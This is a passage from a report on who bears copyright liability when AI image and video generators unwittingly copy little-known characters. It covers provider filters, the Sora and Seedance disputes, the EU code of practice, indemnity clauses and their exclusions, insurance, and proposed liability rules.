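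The 2025 paper describes an alternative that needs no list, an earlier method by Chiba-Okabe and Su that steers the output towards the most general picture that fits the request. If only a few of the possible forest guardians carried a lantern and brass keys, the method might discard them as unusual. It would help much less if the old screenshots dominated the training images that match the prompt, because the guardian from the games would then be the typical result.

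### What commercial services refused in 2026

Hoag and colleagues found in their March 2026 test that current services apply their filters unevenly. Stability AI's commercial models refused about 1 percent of the prompts, and Amazon's Titan Image G2 refused about half. The three open models, which the researchers ran on their own computers, refused none. A downloaded model comes without the filters an operator would add, so the invented operator would have had to build or buy its own.

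The strictest services rely heavily on names. Amazon's two models and Runway's Gen-4 Image refused about 80 percent of prompts that named their subject. Most of the prompts they accepted asked for company logos, and they refused named characters and celebrities almost every time. When prompts described the subject without naming it, all models together refused an average of only 7 to 8 percent. Ordinary users may be refused even less often, because a language model wrote the test descriptions and the services may use similar models to detect them.

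Some owners also get more protection than others. Google's Imagen 3 and Imagen 4 refused superheroes and villains more than three times as often as any other category in the test. Taken together, all the models refused prompts for more mainstream subjects about 1.2 times as often as prompts for less mainstream ones. That gap is small, but a language model could name even the less mainstream characters, so a filter could plausibly cover them too. For a character like the forest guardian, the refusal rate is probably close to the service's rate of mistaken refusals.

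### Who gets onto the lists

Operators have sensible reasons to begin with famous works. Users ask for Batman far more often than for any character from a forgotten game, so one filter entry for him prevents many more copies. Batman's owner is also much more likely to sue, and engineers can test the filter because they know what he looks like. An operator that prioritized works strictly by expected damage would leave most little-known works until last, and there are so many that it might never reach them.

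Sora 2 left it to owners to list the characters they wanted blocked. OpenAI released the model on 30 September 2025 with an app for making and sharing short videos, and a character could appear unless its owner opted out. Harvard Law School's *OpenAI’s “Sora” Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate* (2025) explains that OpenAI had told studios and talent agencies about the policy, and that owners could not request blanket protection for all their works. They had to submit separate requests to block particular characters or report particular videos. Disney has a legal department to handle such requests, but the owner of the old games would have had to hear about the app, find the form and list the guardian and every other character, then do the same for each rival service.

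On 3 October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised rightsholders "more granular control over generation of characters" in *Sora update #1*, similar to the opt-in rule that already applied to real people's likenesses. Owners could specify how users might use their characters, "including not at all", and OpenAI would try to share revenue with those who took part. Altman also warned that some videos would get through that shouldn't. Piracy Monitor's *Warned against uncontrolled infringement* reports that the Motion Picture Association (MPA), the trade body of the major Hollywood studios, replied that preventing infringement remained OpenAI's responsibility.

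An opt-in rule protects small owners only if the service can recognise their characters. The rule is fairer to them in principle, because their characters should stay off the service even if they have never heard of it. But if the software doesn't identify the forest guardian as someone's property, it treats the guardian as a new design whether the rule is opt-in or opt-out.

Stricter filters also blocked lawful requests. Eight days after the launch, according to 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails*, Sora refused prompts for Steamboat Willie and Winnie the Pooh, whose earliest versions are in the public domain in the United States. It also refused Dracula, from an 1897 novel, citing possible "similarity to third-party content". The app evidently recognised well-known characters but was poor at telling which were still protected.

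Disney soon moved from objections to a licensing deal. In December 2025, it announced a three-year agreement that would let Sora users make short videos with more than 200 of its characters, and said it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI. On 24 March 2026, OpenAI said it would shut Sora down and that the two companies were ending the partnership, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). 404 Media reported that users never got to make anything with the licensed characters. The app and website closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave 24 September as the closing date for the API.

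Sora may return in another form. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI was in talks to hand the technology to a new company that makes tools for film production. According to 杨 (2026), in *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora*, the founders include the Hollywood producer Jeffrey Katzenberg and Sora's former head of research, and the two sides had not agreed terms. 毕 (2026), in *Sora关门、TikTok开门，迪士尼IP授权“换轨”*, reports that Disney made a different deal in August 2026, agreeing to let TikTok's creators use material from hundreds of its titles, including Pixar, Marvel and *Star Wars* films.

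### Seedance 2.0 and the Hollywood memorandum

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, launched its video model Seedance 2.0 in February 2026. A clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt spread within days. Its maker said it took a two-line prompt. *MPA's Rivkin calls out ByteDance infringement* (Mann, 2026) reports that the MPA's head, Charles Rivkin, accused ByteDance of launching the service "without meaningful safeguards against infringement".

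Disney sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter about videos with elements of Marvel and *Star Wars*. ByteDance promised to strengthen its safeguards but did not explain how, and the MPA asked for measures it could verify (European Commission, 2026). On 20 February, the MPA sent ByteDance its own cease-and-desist letter, its first to a major AI company, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026). In March, two US senators urged ByteDance to shut down Seedance 2.0. Senator Peter Welch's office published their letter in *Welch, Blackburn, Urge ByteDance to Immediately Shut Down ‘Seedance 2.0’* (2026).

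The MPA and ByteDance ended their dispute without an MPA lawsuit, announcing a memorandum of understanding on 17 August 2026. Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026) calls it a shared framework for maintaining "strong guardrails" on Seedance and on ByteDance's image model Seedream, wherever they are offered through TikTok, the video editor CapCut or the image service Dreamina. PetaPixel's *ByteDance and Hollywood Reach Agreement Over AI Video IP Rights* reports that the safeguards were already part of Seedance 2.5 and Seedream 5.0 Pro, which ByteDance had released the month before. According to TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026), the MPA said ByteDance had acted on its feedback.

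Knapp (2026) noted in *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok* that the companies did not share specific details. Their public statements do not specify which characters the filters cover, whether the software checks prompts or finished videos, how often it fails, or what happens if ByteDance breaks its promise. The MPA had asked for verifiable measures in February, and its members may now be able to verify them, but nobody else can.

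The memorandum also commits the parties to cooperate on protecting only film and television content, according to MLex's *ByteDance, US MPA agree AI safeguards to protect film, TV intellectual property* (2026). The MPA represents companies such as Disney, Netflix and Sony Pictures, which IIPLA names among its members. Independent game makers, comic artists and small foreign animation studios are not represented. They may still benefit a little, because once ByteDance has built software that compares videos with reference pictures of film characters, adding a game character should take little extra work. However, neither side has announced a way for outsiders to submit characters.

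### The EU code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, covers more works than a promise made to film studios. The code is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its copyright chapter commits signatories to "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" that prevent their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way. Signatories must also forbid infringing uses in their terms or, for models released under an open-source licence, warn against them in the documentation. They must name a contact for rightsholders and handle substantiated complaints within a reasonable time.

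This wording protects the forest guardian as much as Mickey Mouse, because it depends on what the model learned, not on a list of owners. It also applies whether the developer runs the model or supplies it to somebody else. Its weakness is the word "proportionate", which lets a developer argue that filters for the most requested characters are proportionate but a search for every obscure one is not. The code sets no error rate for judging that argument.

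Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The first list of signatories, from August 2025, did not include Midjourney or ByteDance. Companies that don't sign must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law if they offer a general-purpose model in the EU, but they have to convince regulators another way that it is adequate.

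The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model and order changes. The Commission can fine a developer for breaking the AI Act, but not for breaking the code, and the maximum fine is 3 percent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

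A small owner gains only indirectly from this. The AI Act's preamble rules out a work-by-work check of training data by the AI Office, and the Office does not award damages. If the owner of the old games complains to a signatory and gets no answer, it can tell the Office, which may see a pattern if many others do the same. The owner still needs a court to stop the copying of one character. The duties fall on developers of general-purpose models, so they would not normally apply to the operator in the invented case, which only runs a finished model, or to a fan who trains a LoRA.

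### An open register of reference images

A public register could cover small owners' works. Any rightsholder would upload a few pictures of each character or asset, and operators would compare their outputs with all of them. Video sites already do something similar for recordings. Scientific American's *Marilyn Monroe in Game of Thrones?* reports that YouTube was full of infringing videos until a lawsuit pushed it to fingerprint every upload. But YouTube gives full access to its matching system only to owners who meet certain conditions, such as holding exclusive rights to a substantial body of material that people often upload. The register would have to omit such conditions to be useful to a webcomic artist.

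Storing the register would cost almost nothing. An index of a million characters, with five pictures each and an embedding of 512 two-byte numbers per picture, would take up about five gigabytes. Checking the claims would be far more expensive. If a clerk took 15 minutes to confirm who owns each character, a million characters would take 250,000 hours, or about a year's work for 140 people. Without such checks, somebody could register a plain antlered figure and block everyone else's antlered figures.

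False matches would be as serious a problem here as in the studio's own search. At the same rate of one per million comparisons, a filter checking against a register of a million works would wrongly flag about 63 percent of pictures that copy none of them. Keeping that below 1 percent would require an error rate about a hundred times lower. An operator can tolerate more errors than a studio, though, because it can discard a flagged picture and generate another, while a studio has to pay somebody to review it. If each picture had the same independent chance of a false match, the service would need to generate an average of 2.7 pictures for each one it delivered. In practice, the same prompt would often trigger the same false match again, and some users would never get the picture they asked for.

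Rightsholders also have objections. A public collection of labelled character art would be well suited to training LoRA files. The register could publish only the embeddings, but operators use different software, so someone would still have to keep the pictures and recalculate the embeddings. International copyright treaties also forbid member countries to make foreign authors' protection depend on formalities, so the register would have to be voluntary for those authors. Owners may fear that operators would treat it as compulsory anyway and blame anyone who had not signed up. Some owners, such as the owner of a series that ended in 1998, may never learn that the register exists.

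### Comparing outputs with the training data

The developer could instead compare each output with its training images. If the model learned the guardian from old screenshots, the filter would check against those screenshots even if nobody had listed them. This is the only filter discussed here that covers a little-known work without its owner having to do anything. Since 2022, GitHub has offered a simpler version for code, an optional filter that suppresses suggestions from its assistant Copilot if they match public code.

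The index would be larger than a register but still manageable. Embeddings of the same size for the 2.3 billion English image-caption pairs in LAION would take about 2.4 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. Software can search collections of this size quickly if approximate results are acceptable.

Deciding what a match means is harder. Every picture of a forest resembles thousands of training pictures, and most of those resemblances are harmless. A redrawn guardian may not closely resemble any single screenshot, and a search for memorised images would miss it for the same reason. The software would have to detect that many of the nearest pictures show the same figure with the same mask, lantern and keys, and nobody has shown that this works reliably for obscure characters. A match also does not show what rights apply to the training picture, which may be in the public domain, under licence,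 or owned by the user who typed the prompt.

Developers also have reasons to resist. They would have to keep the training pictures, or at least their embeddings, for as long as the model is in use. That would give plaintiffs evidence, and storing a collection can itself create liability, as Anthropic's pirated library did in *Bartz*. An operator that downloaded its model could not run the check unless the developer also released the index. The check would also miss designs that came from a user's reference image or a LoRA file.

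A service could avoid some of these difficulties by showing the closest training pictures next to each result and letting the user decide whether to use it. Courts have allowed image search engines to display thumbnails of copyrighted pictures, which gives such a feature some legal support. With this feature, the partners could have seen the old guardian, with its lantern and keys, before they chose their picture. If they had used the picture anyway, they could not have claimed that they did not know the character.

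## Who has agreed by contract to pay

When filters miss a copied character, its owner often makes a claim against the user first, and the user may then ask the AI provider to pay. Whether the provider has agreed to do so depends largely on the user's plan. Plans for individuals generally make the user pay. Several large providers have promised to indemnify business customers, which means paying their legal costs and damages, but exclusions could leave many game studios without this protection.

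### Plans that leave the risk with the user

Under Midjourney's *Terms of Service* (2026), in force since 27 May, customers receive their pictures "as is", with no promise that the pictures do not infringe. Customers must indemnify Midjourney against claims that arise from their use of the pictures, including Midjourney's lawyers' fees. Customers with a claim against Midjourney can recover at most what they paid it during the previous 12 months. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to such documents, recorded the same customer indemnity in its *Midjourney Terms of Service* on 11 September 2026.

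OpenAI's terms for individuals are slightly milder. Under the *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since 1 January, people use outputs at their "sole risk", and OpenAI's liability is capped at 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is higher. Only businesses and organisations have to indemnify OpenAI. Two partners who make game art on a personal subscription would probably count as a business.

Microsoft requires users of its Designer image tool to defend the company against claims, but it promises to defend many of its commercial customers. It also strongly recommends that Designer users consult a lawyer about how they intend to use their pictures. Under its June 2024 terms, Adobe (2024) does not require users to indemnify it for pictures they make from text prompts, but that exemption alone does not oblige Adobe to pay if somebody sues those users.

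### What business customers get

In September 2023, Microsoft (2023) offered to defend commercial customers of its Copilot assistants if somebody sued them for using or distributing an output. It later extended the offer to its Azure OpenAI Service, which businesses use to build their own products, and said it would pay any adverse judgment.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, include a similar indemnity for customers of its API and of ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare. It does not cover ChatGPT Business, the plan for smaller teams. A two-person studio can still get the indemnity by generating its pictures through the API, which has no minimum company size.

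Under terms dated 12 October, Google (2026) indemnifies customers against infringement claims over outputs from listed services they pay for. In April, Google Cloud's (2026) list included the Gemini models, Imagen for images and Veo for video. Google also indemnifies customers against claims that its training infringed, but that second indemnity does not help a studio facing a claim over a particular picture.

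Under its product-specific licensing terms, *PSLT* (2024), Adobe indemnifies customers for pictures from its Firefly generator if their plan includes this protection. The protection begins only when the customer downloads or otherwise exports the picture. Amazon indemnifies customers for outputs of its own models, such as Nova and Titan.

| Company | Who and what is covered | Are outputs included? | Cap on the indemnity | Main exclusions |
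|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Customers of the API and of ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare | Yes | None | Reason to know; unused safeguards; modification or combination; trademark; beta services |
| Google | Paying customers of listed services | Yes, if unmodified | None under the standard cloud terms | Reason to know; bypassed filters; use after a rightsholder's notice; trademark; free use and previews |
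| Microsoft | Commercial customers of Copilot and Azure OpenAI | Yes | None under the standard customer agreement | Reason to know; disabled filters; inputs without rights; trademark; missing safeguards |
| Adobe | Firefly customers with a qualifying plan | Yes, after export | Set by the main agreement | Modification; combination; context; infringing reference images; beta features; other companies' models |
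| Amazon | Customers of Amazon's own listed models | Yes | None | Reason to know; disabled filters; infringing inputs; infringement caused by fine-tuning |

An uncapped indemnity is valuable because legal fees can far exceed a year of subscription payments. The May 2025 version of the OpenAI services agreement exempts the output indemnity from any limit and bars OpenAI from materially weakening it without the customer's written consent. ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) quotes the same exemption for indemnities from OpenAI's business terms dated January 2026.

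Anthropic has indemnified paying commercial customers for Claude's outputs since January 2024. The indemnity excludes some claims, including those arising from modification or combination. Claude writes text and code, so a studio would be more likely to need the indemnity for dialogue than for character art. Customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock also accept Anthropic's terms, which AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* reproduces.

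### The exclusions that decide real cases

OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all refuse to pay if the customer knew or should have known that the output was likely to infringe. A studio that publishes a recognisable Darth Vader will have trouble getting paid under these terms, even if its prompt never named him. The owners of the forest guardian could hardly argue that the two partners should have recognised a character from games that nobody has sold since 1998, so on this point an indemnity is worth more to the customer when the work is obscure.

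That advantage ends when the rightsholder's letter arrives. Google excludes any use of the output after such a notice, and under OpenAI's terms the letter would probably give the studio reason to know. A studio that wants to stay covered therefore has to take the character out of its game quickly, even if it thinks the claim is weak.

Customers also lose protection if they switch off, ignore or evade the safeguards. OpenAI goes further and excludes customers who "did not use" a relevant filtering or safety feature that it provided. A studio could lose protection by overlooking an optional check for copied material, so it should find out which tools its plan includes and keep a record of the settings.

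Microsoft sets stricter conditions for customers who build their own products on a configurable service, such as a game that generates characters during play. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* requires these customers to build in an instruction telling the model to avoid copyright infringement, test the product for copied material, deal with any significant copying, and keep a report to show Microsoft if somebody sues. The analyst David Berry (2025) judged that few customers would meet these conditions. The required instruction will do little to prevent copying of the forest guardian if it works no better than the generic negative prompt that He and colleagues tested.

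Most of these indemnities exclude trademark claims when the customer uses the output in trade, though Adobe's 2024 terms cover them. The exclusion matters for famous characters, whose owners often hold trademarks in names and logos and can sue for both copyright and trademark infringement. It matters less for the old games, because US law presumes that an owner has abandoned a trademark after three consecutive years without use.

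These companies generally exclude previews from their indemnities, and new models often appear first as previews. Google offers no indemnity for previews and limits its total liability for them to $25,000 or the contract's normal limit, whichever is lower. A studio that pays for a service may therefore have no protection for pictures made with the service's newest image feature. Adobe (2024) excludes beta features from its Firefly indemnity, along with anything that another company's model generates inside an Adobe program.

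The companies' terms differ more for models that a customer has fine-tuned, or trained further on its own material. OpenAI excludes outputs if the customer had no right to use the fine-tuning files. A Google clause in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples* similarly excludes customers who lacked the rights to their training material, so a studio that used only its own drawings could remain covered. That wording predates May 2026, when Google Cloud replaced the term "Fine-Tuned Google Model" with "Modified Google Model" and changed the definition. Adobe excludes customisation and fine-tuning from the indemnity for its Experience Cloud marketing products.

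### Why editing a picture can cost the studio its cover

The exclusion for modified outputs probably matters most to game makers, because almost every studio edits generated art before release. The companies word this exclusion quite differently.

| Company | What it excludes | Likely effect on a studio that cleans up and animates the guardian |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Any output that the customer modified, transformed or combined with another company's products | Probably no cover |
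| Google | Claims about anything other than an unmodified output | Perhaps cover for the original picture, but not for the animated figure |
| Adobe | Claims to the extent that they arise from the modification or combination | Some cover, if the infringing details were in the original picture |
| Microsoft | Modifications that the customer knows or should know are likely to infringe | Probably cover |

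Under Adobe's wording, the partners could argue that their editing caused none of the infringement, because the rightsholder is complaining about the mask, lantern and keys, which Firefly drew. OpenAI's exclusion doesn't require the editing to have caused the infringement. This may be deliberate, because the May 2025 agreement excludes claims "to the extent arising from" changes to OpenAI's services, but the newer clause on outputs ends the protection when somebody has modified the output.

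The combination exclusion may be even broader. Read literally, it would end the studio's cover if the studio put even an untouched picture into a game, because the game is a product that OpenAI does not provide. The partners would have a good argument against that reading, since OpenAI promises to cover the customer's "use or distribution" of outputs, and that promise would mean little if ordinary commercial use cancelled it. Courts often interpret unclear terms against the company that wrote them, but a small studio would have to spend money to get that interpretation.

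These exclusions also discourage the studio from replacing striking details it never requested, even though doing so is a sensible precaution. If it replaces too few and the figure still infringes, OpenAI can refuse to pay because the studio changed the picture. Whether or not the partners edit the picture, keeping the original file and their prompt would help them show which details came from the model.

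### The forest guardian under two contracts

Suppose the partners' image service copied its terms from either Midjourney's consumer contract or OpenAI's contract for API and enterprise customers. The rightsholder settles for $10,000, and the studio's lawyer charges $15,000.

| Step | Consumer plan | Enterprise plan |
|---|---|---|
| The partners generate the guardian | The service promises nothing about infringement | The service promises to cover claims over the output |
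| They do not recognise it | No effect; the studio still has no cover | The exclusion for reason to know does not apply |
| They clean up and animate the picture | No effect; the studio still has no cover | The studio probably loses its cover |
| They put it in the game | No effect; the studio still has no cover | The studio may lose its cover even without any editing |
| They settle and pay the lawyer | The studio pays $25,000 | The service pays $25,000 if no exclusion applies; otherwise the studio does |
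| They keep selling after the letter | The studio pays for any further claim | The studio probably pays for any further claim |
| They replace the figure and redo the animations | The studio pays | The studio pays |

As the last row shows, OpenAI's agreement covers sums payable to third parties, but not the studio's own repair work or the sales it loses while the game is unavailable. For a small game, these could cost more than the settlement.

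On the consumer plan, the studio's bill could rise above $25,000. If the rightsholder also sues the service, and the service spends $40,000 on its defence, the service can demand that sum from the studio under the customer indemnity. A court might refuse to make the partners pay for infringement that the service itself committed, but they would first have to contest the demand. If they had a claim of their own and had paid $30 a month for a year, they could recover at most $360. Midjourney's terms would also require them to go to arbitration, with each side paying its own lawyers.

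An enterprise customer can also face a demand from its supplier. Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI's customers indemnify OpenAI against claims related to their applications and content. If an exclusion ends OpenAI's output indemnity and the rightsholder sues both companies, OpenAI might argue that the customer owes it money. The customer would answer that the output indemnity puts this risk on OpenAI, but that argument works only if the indemnity still applies.

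Even a customer with full cover gives up some control. It must notify OpenAI promptly, cooperate, and let OpenAI choose the lawyers and run the defence. OpenAI can settle without the customer's consent only if the settlement imposes no liability on the customer, doesn't restrict its rights and includes no admission of fault. OpenAI might want to fight a claim that could encourage others, even if the partners might prefer to pay a small sum to end it.

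### Downloaded models

A studio that downloads a model and runs it on its own computer usually has nobody to claim against. Developers normally release open-weight models "as is", without a warranty against infringement. Meta's Llama licence also requires the user to indemnify Meta against claims that arise from using the model. The maker of a LoRA file has usually promised nothing either.

The operator in the invented case has the same problem, because it downloaded its model from a hosting platform. If it offered an indemnity to attract business customers, it could not pass any claims on to the developer. A large company can spread the cost of claims over millions of subscriptions, but one serious lawsuit could ruin a small operator. Customers should therefore also consider whether the company offering an indemnity could afford to pay.

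One exception is IBM, which indemnifies customers for outputs of its openly released Granite models if they run them on its watsonx platform. Customers who download the models and run them elsewhere do not get this protection, so getting it would mean buying IBM's hosting too.

### What the studio has promised its publisher and store

The studio has also made promises. In a typical publishing contract, a game studio guarantees that its game infringes nobody's rights and agrees to indemnify the publisher if it does. Such a guarantee often applies even if the studio could not have known about the infringement. The partners could ask to limit it to infringements they knew about, which would have protected them in the case of the forest guardian. A publisher has good reason to refuse, because the limit would leave it with the risk of a picture it did not make.

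Some publishers avoid the question by banning generated art. Tim Bender, who runs the strategy-game publisher Hooded Horse, said in January 2026 that the company's contracts forbid AI assets. A studio that breaks such a ban can owe its publisher money even if the art doesn't infringe any copyright.

Steam allows generated content, but under rules that Valve introduced in January 2024 and clarified in January 2026, studios must describe any that ships with the game or appears on its store page or in its marketing. They do not have to report tools that only make their work more efficient. If a game generates content while people play, the studio must also explain how it prevents illegal material, and players can report any that appears. Studios that overlook generated art, as Pearl Abyss did in *Crimson Desert*, can easily give Valve an inaccurate answer.

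Disclosure does not shift liability to Valve, and the studio separately promises in its distribution agreement that the game contains no infringing content. Before 2024, Valve rejected some games because their makers could not show that they held rights to the image model's training material. Its current rules are easier to satisfy, but they leave the studio responsible for a resemblance that neither the studio nor Valve noticed.

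The partners have guaranteed to the store that nothing in the game infringes, but their image service has either guaranteed them nothing or attached exclusions to its guarantee. If the rightsholder recovered the store's $18,000 commission, the store could try to collect that sum from the studio, which might have nobody to collect it from.

### What insurers exclude and offer

Insurance could cover this gap, but a small business's ordinary liability policy rarely does. The standard US general liability policy covers copyright infringement only in the insured company's advertisements, so it might pay a claim over the guardian's appearance on the store page but probably not one over its appearance in the game.

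Even that limited cover is becoming less certain. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI. Verisk, which drafts policy wording for the industry, wrote one version that removes only cover for advertising and similar injuries and another that excludes more. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a still broader exclusion for errors and omissions and some other business policies. Insurers choose whether to add these clauses, so two studios that pay similar premiums may have quite different protection.

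An errors and omissions policy for media companies suits the partners better, because it can cover infringement in the game itself. Insurers commonly ask how an applicant clears the rights to its material, and a studio should disclose that it uses generated art. If it hides this, the insurer may refuse to pay or cancel the policy. The partners should also check whether the policy covers the cost of replacing a character, which the indemnities do not cover.

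Some insurers now sell policies specifically for AI. In 2025, Armilla began offering cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected, such as a customer-service chatbot that starts giving wrong answers. This cover is a poor fit for the forest guardian, because the image service did what the partners asked and delivered a picture they liked.

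### What an indemnity means for the rightsholder

A company that offers an indemnity accepts part of the risk, but doesn't necessarily consider itself legally responsible for the output. In October 2023, OpenAI told the U.S. Copyright Office that the analysis of infringing outputs "starts with the user", according to Blaze Media. The next month, it announced Copyright Shield, an indemnity for business customers. The two positions are compatible, because a company can believe its customers are liable and still cover their legal costs to win their business.

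The promise binds only the company and its customer. The owner of the old games cannot claim against OpenAI under the studio's contract, and it still has to prove infringement against the studio. The owner may benefit indirectly if OpenAI covers the claim, since the studio's two partners have little money. But it may also face OpenAI's lawyers over a claim worth $1,500.

No payment under any of these indemnities had been publicly reported by early December 2026. This is weak evidence about whether the companies keep their promises, because most of the prominent lawsuits name developers and operators rather than their customers, and a company that settles for a customer will usually want to keep the terms confidential. Still, customers have no published example of how these companies apply the exclusions, including whether a customer who cleans up a picture loses the indemnity.

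## Arguments over who should bear the cost

Each provider's contract divides the cost of an unwitting copy on terms the provider chose, and a two-person studio can only accept or decline them. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, warn that suppliers may settle who is liable through their contracts while scholars and lawmakers are still debating it. *Talkin Bout AI Generation* considers rules ranging from no copyright liability to shutting down generative AI completely. The proposals below lie between these extremes and differ mainly over who is best placed to prevent a copy.

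### Who can avoid a copy most cheaply

The Cato Institute's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users' Securities Violations* explains that economists usually want a loss to fall on the "least cost avoider", the party that can prevent it most cheaply. A party that has to pay for a harm has reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm. If the loss falls on someone else, society pays more for the same protection or goes without it.

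Suppose that an image service generates ten million pictures a month. If users check every picture for infringement at a cost of $0.50 each, mostly in time, the total is $5 million. The operator could check them all centrally for $1 million, so it appears able to prevent infringement at lower cost.

But users discard most pictures. If they publish one in ten and check only those, they spend $500,000. The central check can also block pictures wrongly, because the operator cannot tell whether a user has a licence, will keep the picture private or is making a parody. If it wrongly blocks 1 percent of the ten million pictures, and each mistake costs a user $10 in time and lost value, the mistakes add $1 million and bring the total cost of the central check to $2 million.

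The comparison also depends on how many copies each check catches. Suppose 1,000 of the million published pictures would infringe without any check. The table compares a month in which all 1,000 show famous characters with one in which all 1,000 show little-known ones.

| Characters copied | Who checks | Monthly cost | Share caught | Cost per copy prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | Users | $500,000 | 95% | $526 |
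| Famous | Operator | $2 million | 95% | $2,105 |
| Little-known | Users | $500,000 | 5% | $10,000 |
| Little-known | Operator | $2 million | 50% | $4,000 |

On these invented figures, users are the cheapest avoiders for Darth Vader and the operator is the cheapest avoider for the forest guardian. The 50 percent catch rate is the most doubtful figure, because nobody has shown that a central check works reliably for obscure characters. If the check caught fewer than 20 percent of them, the operator would no longer be the cheapest avoider for the forest guardian.

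Even $4,000 may be too much to spend. The claim over the guardian was worth about $1,500, and if that fairly measures the harm, spending $4,000 to prevent it is wasteful no matter who pays. The principle then implies that some copying of little-known works isn't worth preventing, which leaves the question of who should compensate the owners.

Under strict liability, somebody compensates the owner even if everyone was careful. Goold, in a book reviewed in *Dangerous Intellectual Property* (2024), proposes replacing strict liability for copyright and patent infringement with negligence, under which defendants are liable only if they failed to take reasonable care. *A Radical Restructuring* likewise argues that accidental infringers who took due care should owe nothing. The two partners might then pay nothing if they had run an image search and found no match. The owner of the old games would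 bear the loss, although it had no say in the training and gained nothing from the service.

### Liability on the operator for unrequested matches

One proposed rule would make the operator pay when a picture contains protected details that the user did not request. Cohen gives the strongest argument for moving the cost away from users. He calls strict user liability "neither just nor effective", because punishment cannot teach people to avoid something beyond their control. Product law provides a precedent. *AI and the law* (2024) links the rise of strict liability for defective products in the 20th century to the growing complexity of production. The partners are like someone who buys a complicated machine and cannot inspect its parts.

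In Cohen's own version, the company that provides the model pays if the copied work appears too often in the training data. Experts for both sides would examine the data, and nobody would have to work out what the user intended. The company could reduce its risk by cleaning the data, or pass the cost to a supplier that had promised clean data. The company would probably have to pay for copying the guardian, because there are many screenshots and fan drawings of it. But the policy places no restrictions on users, so it would also protect someone who typed the guardian's name. It also assumes the differentially private training described earlier.

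The main objection is that operators would block too much. *AI and Copyright Law*, an article by a University of Texas law professor in *Issues in Science and Technology*, explains that measures that prevent infringement also restrict lawful uses, and that the company receives only a small part of the value of those uses. If an operator earns one cent per picture, roughly the rate on Hailuo AI's largest plan, and each award of statutory damages is $750, it would lose money if more than one picture in 75,000 led to an award. It might then refuse every request for an antlered guardian, even if some users would have paid $50 for one.

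This is a particular problem for little-known works because the operator doesn't know which details to avoid. It can block Batman without blocking all men in capes, but to be sure of avoiding a forest guardian it has never heard of, it would have to block all forest guardians. A narrower rule could reduce the problem by making the operator pay a normal licence fee for a first accidental copy and more only if it ignored a notice.

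Contracts could also defeat the rule. If the operator pays the rightsholder and then recovers the money under a customer indemnity, the partners still bear the cost. Lawmakers would have to prohibit such clauses, at least for details the customer did not request.

### Liability on the user who publishes

Ira Rothken, a lawyer who advises internet and video game companies, takes the opposite view in Techdirt's *Copyright Liability On LLMs Should Mostly Fall On The Prompter*. His argument concerns language models, but much of it applies to pictures. He argues that students, journalists and lawyers may use the same output in different ways, some of which are fair use and some infringement. The developer cannot predict these uses, and examining everyone's prompts could expose medical details or trade secrets. Rothken still expects developers to maintain safeguards.

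Users also know how much is at stake. Cohen contrasts a novelist writing a bestseller with someone writing a wedding toast, who can tolerate a much higher risk of copying. A central check would treat the two alike, while a rule based on publication would give the novelist more reason to be careful.

A management professor at New York University, also writing in Issues in Science and Technology, regards checking before publication as basic diligence and points to plagiarism detectors and the matching software that video sites use. A legal opinion reported by CTech recommends searching for similar works, documenting the prompt and, where possible, asking the system about its sources. The opinion compares generated material to orphan works, whose owners nobody can identify or find after a reasonable search.

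The professor was responding to a hypothetical case that the legal scholar Michael Goodyear describes in *Who Is Responsible for AI Copyright Infringement?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. In it, a student called Shane asks Claude for a love song, and the lyrics resemble Taylor Swift's "Love Story". Shane might have discovered the resemblance by searching for a few lines, but the partners had only a picture. Fast Company Middle East argues that inexperienced users cannot be expected to learn best practices for avoiding infringement.

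Making users pay can change what they do even if they cannot recognise a copy. They might publish fewer generated pictures, redraw the most distinctive details or choose a service with a better indemnity. As with checking, the argument is stronger for a large publisher than for the partners, who would probably have to either accept a risk they cannot measure or do without generated art.

### Responsibility divided by who supplied the detail

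A third rule depends on where the protected details came from. In *Who Is Liable for Infringing Generative AI Output?*, the law professor Sean Pager comes closest to this view. He considers users directly liable if they write a prompt intended to produce expression from a specific protected work and receive something substantially similar. He considers the AI system liable if its model learned from the work and the output is substantially similar. In practice, the company behind the system would pay.

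Pager also argues that assembling a library of protected works and making it available for users to copy meets the volitional conduct requirement. This argument applies less well to the hypothetical operator, because the operator downloaded a finished model and did not assemble a library.

The rule's main advantage is that it holds users responsible for what they ask for and companies responsible for what their models add. However, applying it means reconstructing what happened, and Cohen warns that deciding whether an existing indemnity applies can already require a complex forensic analysis of prompts, training files and other tools. The company often holds any evidence that exists. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) reports that a court ordered OpenAI to produce a sample of 20 million de-identified chat logs. The owner of a forgotten game could hardly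 afford to analyse that much material.

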